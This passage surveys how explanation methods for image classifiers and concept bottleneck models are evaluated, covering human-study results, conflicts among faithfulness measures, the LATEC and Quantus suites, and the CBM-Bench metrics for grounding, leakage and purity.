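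Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) measured participants' decisions as well as their opinions in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve dermatology clinicians diagnosed ten skin images using a concept bottleneck model, and 104 other people played blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Some participants could change the concept scores and see how the model's prediction changed, and some of these also saw heatmaps.

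Concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve the accuracy of those decisions. Changing the scores often increased trust, which was sometimes misplaced. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that a list of concepts, with or without maps, helps people make better decisions.

The maps may have affected how much people checked the model. Clinicians with maps changed the concept scores 11 times, and those without maps changed them 82 times. But only seven of the twelve clinicians changed any scores, so one or two very active people could explain the gap. The gap was much smaller in the blackjack study, where the groups with maps made 115 changes and the comparable groups without them made 128.

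Studies of other combinations of text and images conflict on how explanations affect people's confidence in AI advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with AI advice. Written explanations made them rely on the advice too much, and adding heatmaps reduced this effect. But AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports an experiment in which 220 physicians accepted an AI diagnosis faster when the explanation pointed to features of the X-ray they were viewing, whether or not the diagnosis was right. A map may make people more careful when they can use it to check a written claim, but less careful when it is the only explanation they see.

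## Whether the measures agree and what benchmark suites combine

Researchers can test a measure of explanation quality much as psychologists test a questionnaire, by checking whether it gives the same result twice, whether it ranks an explanation known to be better above a worse one, and whether it agrees with other measures of the same property.

### Testing a measure

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied checks of this kind to measures for concepts in small language models. They repeated each measurement and correlated the two sets of results. They also compared results across batches of text with Cronbach's alpha:

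*α* = [*J* / (*J* − 1)] · (*σ*²_total − Σⱼ *σ*²ⱼ) / *σ*²_total,

where *J* is the number of batches, *σ*²ⱼ is the variance of the scores in batch *j*, and *σ*²_total is the variance of their sum. For two batches with equal variances and a correlation of *r*, alpha is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The correlation therefore has to be about 0.82 to reach 0.9, the minimum that Li and colleagues required.

Four measures were not consistent enough. In one, a language model described a concept and predicted where the concept would be active, but the results changed too much between runs. Results varied too much between batches for the other three, which were a gradient-based measure of faithfulness and two measures of readability based on how often words occur together.

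The remaining faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, and with measures of readability at 0 to 0.3. On the scale that Li and colleagues used, 0.5 means that two measures put about three out of four pairs of concepts in the same order. Which of two concepts is rated more faithful may therefore depend on the measure. The experiments do not show which measures to trust for images, but the same checks apply to measures for images.

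Checking a measure against a known ranking is harder because researchers rarely know which explanation is better. Kumar and Ahuja solved this for SURF by constructing a perfect explanation and two progressively worse ones. MetaQuantus, a tool from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), instead checks whether a measure stays stable under small disturbances and changes under large ones. This requirement is modest because a measure could meet it and still be unable to rank two reasonable methods.

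### Why insertion and deletion disagree

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs. They also blurred the maps from two gradient methods. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, where the ROAD column is a deletion area computed with ROAD's infill:

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing game |
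|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 14.0% | 91.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 15.0% | 86.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 96.9% | 81.7% |
| The same, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.213 | 45.0% | 82.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| The same, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.185 | 49.1% | 89.0% |

Integrated gradients had the best deletion area of the eight methods but the second-worst insertion area. Across all eight, the rank correlation between the two tests was about −0.6, so methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

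Part of this conflict arises because gradient methods produce sparse maps of scattered pixels. Deleting those pixels quickly disrupts the network, but restoring them alone does not produce a recognisable object. Blurring the maps moved SmoothGrad from last place to third on ROAD, even though blurring adds no information about the network. This fits the bias towards blurry maps that Song, Cha and Seo found.

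Vandersmissen and Oramas also correlated the tests across images, separately for each method, and again found that insertion and deletion conflicted. This evidence is weaker because when a network is very confident about an image, its probability tends to stay high in both tests. That improves the insertion area and worsens the deletion area regardless of what the map shows.

Each test's results were more consistent across versions of the same test. When the researchers changed the replacement values or removed 9×9 blocks instead of single pixels, the rank correlations were 0.78–0.95 for insertion and 0.87–0.97 for deletion.

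The pointing game had almost no correlation with the other measures, and Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against using it. Their results show that it cannot replace a test of faithfulness. But every method scored between 80% and 93% on it, which left little variation to correlate with the other measures. The pointing game can still detect when a map for "beak" marks the tail.

Measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that measures often differ because they test different claims. Suppose a classifier's score for "zebra" is min(1, head + legs) + 0.3 × grass. If all three features are present with a value of 1, the score is 1.3.

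| Explanation | Loss when only this feature remains | Loss when only this feature is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.3 | 0 |
| Grass | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A sufficiency test, which keeps only the named feature, scores "head" higher than "grass". A comprehensiveness test, which removes the named feature, scores "grass" higher. Both results are correct, because the head alone is almost enough for the prediction, but the network can use the legs instead when the head is removed. Insertion and deletion extend these two tests to a whole ranking of regions.

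Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose a measure according to what the user is meant to learn from the explanation. They studied explanations that score or select input features, but concept contributions have the same ambiguity. This reasoning does not justify the effect of blurring, however, because no user wants to know how smooth a map is.

Measures conflict in other studies too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the best method on one measure was often the worst on another. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, five faithfulness measures correlated strongly with one another, while two did not correlate with the rest. The five may be near-duplicates, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measures.

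### Quantus and LATEC

Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, makes it easier to apply many measures to the same explanations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups:

- faithfulness
- robustness, or stability under small changes to the input
- localisation
- complexity, or how many features an explanation uses
- randomisation, which covers tests with scrambled weights or labels
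- axiomatic measures, which check formal properties, such as whether contributions add up to the score.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger experiment called LATEC. It applies 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity to 17 heatmap methods, using photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. It covers 7,560 combinations of measure, method, dataset and network.

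The researchers checked whether the measures within a group ranked each method more consistently than random rankings would. For photographs, the measures passed this check in a large majority of cases for three methods, but in only about 27% of cases for Score-CAM and three other methods. Random rankings would pass about 10% of the time.

Klein and colleagues rank the methods separately on each measure and report the spread of the ranks as well as their average. A method that ranks first on one measure and seventeenth on another has an average rank of 9, the same as a method that ranks ninth on both. In the image tests, Grad-CAM was average on faithfulness and good on robustness, but it scored very low on both for three-dimensional scans.

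The complexity measures agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues do not trust them. Measures can agree because they share a flaw, and these treat each pixel separately. As a result, they ranked Grad-CAM's maps as more complex than noisy pixel maps. A smooth patch of 400 adjacent pixels counts as more complex than 100 dots scattered over the image, although most people would find the patch simpler.

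LATEC leaves out localisation measures, which need marked regions, and tests only heatmaps. Its results show which methods do better than others, but not whether any is faithful enough to use.

### CBM-Bench

Alshami and colleagues designed CBM-Bench to compare concept bottleneck models (CBMs). For supervised CBMs, which learn from labelled concepts, it covers five properties:

- **Spatial grounding:** whether the evidence for a concept lies in the right place, measured with the energy pointing game (EPG) and SUB.
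- **Leakage:** whether a concept score reveals more about the class than the true concept label does.
- **Purity:** whether each labelled concept has one clear match among the predicted concepts.
- **Output completeness:** how quickly accuracy falls as the most useful concepts are deleted, and recovers as they are restored.
- **Semantic coherence:** whether a concept's maps mark similar things in different images.

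The team trained six models based on ResNet50, three times each. Three are "hard" CBMs, which pass yes-or-no concepts to the part that predicts the class. These are AR-CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, and two versions of SCBM, which models how concepts vary together. The other three are "soft" models, which pass on richer values. These are the original CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM) and MCBM, which adds noise to its concept values during training.

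The datasets are CUB, with 112 concepts for 200 bird species; PartImageNet, with 40 parts for 158 classes; and the single-object images of Pascal-Part, with 89 parts for 20 classes. These are the main results for CUB:

| Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | EPG, Grad-CAM | EPG, Guided Grad-CAM | EPG, input × gradient | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM (hard) | 96% | 72% | 0.376 | 0.646 | 0.271 | 0.088 |
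| SCBM, amortised (hard) | 96% | 73% | 0.371 | 0.684 | 0.293 | 0.071 |
| SCBM, global (hard) | 96% | 73% | 0.344 | 0.663 | 0.258 | 0.074 |
| Original CBM (soft) | 95% | 70% | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 | 0.097 |
| CEM (soft) | 96% | 73% | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.288 | 0.465 |
| MCBM (soft) | 72% | 74% | 0.260 | 0.525 | 0.293 | 0.114 |

Five of the six models predicted at least 95% of the concepts correctly, yet with Grad-CAM at most 40% of a map's positive values fell inside the marked region. This is still well above the EPG of about 0.12 that an uninformative, uniform map would have, given that the mask sizes reported for CUB average about 12% of the image.

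However, those sizes are for whole birds. If the EPG uses the same masks, a map for "blue crown" that covers the bird's feet gets a perfect score, so the CUB scores show only whether the evidence was on the bird.

The masks for individual parts in PartImageNet and Pascal-Part cover about 7% and 5% of the image on average. The Grad-CAM scores were 0.112–0.174 on PartImageNet and 0.056–0.074 on Pascal-Part. On Pascal-Part, the maps were therefore hardly better than uniform ones.

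Semantic coherence was 46–52% on CUB and 34–40% on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the maps often cover the whole object or a large area around the part, so they can be consistent without being precise.

### The heatmap method is part of the score

Guided Grad-CAM raised the original CBM's EPG on CUB from 0.280 to 0.652 with no change to the model. The ranking of the models also depended on the attribution method. CEM ranked first with Grad-CAM, while the amortised SCBM ranked first with Guided Grad-CAM. MCBM ranked last with both but tied for first with input × gradient.

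Across the six models, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM was 0.54 on CUB, and input × gradient had a correlation of −0.03 with each of them. On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, but −0.37 and −0.26, respectively, with input × gradient. Six models are too few for precise estimates, but these results give no reason to trust a ranking based on one heatmap method.

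Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues, so its higher scores do not make it the best choice. A method that traces a bird's outline would get a high EPG score on whole-bird masks whether or not the model used the bird to make its decision.

A low EPG could therefore mean that the model uses the wrong image region or that the heatmap does not show which region it uses. Alshami and colleagues found low scores on both part datasets with all three methods, which makes the first explanation more likely. Removing the marked part and a matched control region, as Yan and colleagues did, would test this without a heatmap.

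SUB does not need one either. The six models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of its images and correctly rejected the old one in 50–61%. The average of the two was 41–46% for every model, below the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same answer.

CEM averaged 42% here but 66% in the study by Bader and colleagues. Their CEM was also less accurate on CUB, at 77.9% compared with 96%, so the same type of model can behave very differently depending on its training.

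### Leakage, purity and deletion

CBM-Bench computes the leakage of a concept as

leakage = max(0, [*I*(*c*, *y*) − *I*(*c**, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *c* is the predicted concept, *c** is its true label and *y* is the class. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and *I* is the number of bits by which knowing the concept reduces it. If a CBM scores "striped" at 0.97 for every tiger and 0.91 for every zebra, the true label says nothing about which animal it is, but the score reveals it completely, so the leakage is 1.

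The hard models had almost no leakage, and the soft models had more, especially on the two part datasets. Part of this difference is inevitable because a yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit. Identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes about 7.3 bits, so a hard concept's leakage could not exceed about 0.14. The score also measures one concept at a time and can miss information that several concepts carry together.

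The class accuracies on PartImageNet are stronger evidence of leakage. A classifier trained on the true yes-or-no concepts reached about 12%, because 40 parts are not enough to distinguish 158 classes. The hard models reached 9–10%, but the soft models reached 71–75%. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore have come from information that the concept labels do not contain.

Alshami and colleagues measure purity by comparing each labelled concept with every predicted one and subtracting the second-best agreement from the best. If the two best agreements are 0.8 and 0.5, the purity is 0.3. Hard models scored higher on all three datasets. A low score can also come from the data, since two parts that always appear together will match each other's predictions equally well.

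When concepts were deleted on CUB, CEM lost accuracy much more slowly than the other models, with a deletion area of 0.465 compared with 0.071 to 0.114 for the others. CEM evidently relies on many concepts to predict a class, so a short list of concepts would explain less of its decision.

However, a low deletion area can reflect a model's low initial accuracy. The hard models had areas of only 0.008–0.010 on PartImageNet, but their accuracy was at most 10% before any concepts were deleted.

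### Combining the scores into an intervention risk

One advantage of CBMs is that users can intervene by correcting a wrong concept. Alshami and colleagues estimate how risky this is by adding three scores:

intervention risk = leakage + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers give them equal weights as a transparent default. They call the sum a heuristic, report its parts separately and allow other weights if users fix them before the evaluation.

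The terms have equal ranges but not equal influence, because some scores vary much more than others. On CUB, the highest and lowest Grad-CAM EPGs differ by 0.143. Switching the original CBM from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM lowers its risk by 0.372 without changing the model. The choice of heatmap can therefore matter more than the largest difference in grounding between the models.

The sum also depends on the dataset, since small parts lower the EPG and raise the apparent risk. And it can make a useless model look safe. On PartImageNet, the hard models had lower risk than the soft ones but could hardly classify anything. A more direct test would correct one wrong concept at a time and record how often the class prediction improves. Researchers could then check whether the risk score predicts this rate.

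### Models that discover their own concepts

Unsupervised CBMs have no concept labels to compare with, so CBM-Bench tests them on output completeness, semantic coherence, polysemanticity (whether one concept responds to several unrelated things) and dictionary disentanglement (whether the concepts' directions are distinct). Of the five models it tests, DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM use sparse autoencoders, while SALF-CBM and D-CBM do not.

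Coherence was low for all five methods, and MSAE had the highest average. Deleting a few concepts usually made accuracy collapse. The main exception was CFM, whose accuracy fell more gradually on CUB and PartImageNet.

The researchers tried two measures of polysemanticity, which gave conflicting results for CFM and MSAE. The older one uses a vision-language model to describe the regions that activate a concept, then measures how varied the descriptions are. CFM and MSAE scored among the worst models on it, which contradicts earlier user studies. The researchers' own measure groups the regions by their DINOv2 features and checks whether they form separate clusters. By this measure, CFM and MSAE were the best on the three main datasets.

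Preferring a measure because it gives the expected answer is risky, so Alshami and colleagues also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. Their ratings correlated at 0.513 with the new measure and 0.175 with the old one. This supports the new measure, but the larger correlation has the larger reported p-value (0.023, against 0.002 for the smaller one), which could not happen if both were calculated from the same number of concepts.

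Dictionary disentanglement is one minus the average positive cosine similarity between concept directions. All three autoencoder models scored high, but random directions would too, because they are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In DN-CBM's 768 dimensions, they would score about 0.99. Averaging also hides duplicates. If each of DN-CBM's 6,144 concepts had one exact copy, the score would fall by less than 0.001.

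### What a comparable report must state

Two studies can use the same measure and still get results that aren't comparable. The table lists the details readers need and, for each one, a result it can change.

| Detail | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | In tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, combining layers raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 points for the smallest objects but by 1 point for the largest. |
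| Target score | Evidence shared by two classes can matter for a logit but not for a probability. |
| Map method | On CUB, MCBM's EPG ranked last with Grad-CAM and tied for first with input × gradient. |
| Threshold | The same map can match a marked region perfectly at one threshold and only half as well at another. |
| Replacement strategy | On breast scans, Grad-CAM hardly beat a random order with black patches but clearly beat it with attention masking. |
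| Random baseline | An EPG of 0.07 is no better than a uniform map on PartImageNet but slightly better than one on Pascal-Part. |
| Missing concepts | With ResNet18, CLIP-Dissect beat CE-FAM on a score that leaves out missing concepts but lost on one that counts them as misses. |

One choice in defining the target score is whether to use the logit or the probability. If removing an animal's head lowers the logits for "zebra" and "horse" equally, and no other class is plausible, the zebra's probability does not change. The head then looks important when measured by the logit but irrelevant when measured by the probability.

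The other choice is whether to explain the predicted class or the true one, which Poolpol and colleagues also list among the settings that affect removal tests. Vandersmissen and Oramas used the true class to compare two classifiers on the same images. ResNet-50 misclassified about 24% of those images, so its maps for them explained a class that the network had not chosen.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare the EPG with a baseline by dividing it by the share of the image that the marked region covers. They call the result lift, and a uniform map always has a lift of 1. An EPG of 0.40 in a region that covers 12% of the image is a lift of about 3.3. Removal tests need a random order of removal as their baseline.

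Researchers also need a rule for missing results. The EPG of a map with no positive values is zero divided by zero, so a researcher has to count it as a failure or leave it out. Leaving it out can raise the score of a method that returns blank maps for difficult images. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report discarding images in which the predicted class had no marked box, which left 1,401 of 1,500, so readers can judge how much the exclusions might matter.

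They also used separate images to choose their method's layers and other settings before the final test. Without that separation, a new method can gain an advantage simply because its designers tried more settings on the test images for it than for its rivals.
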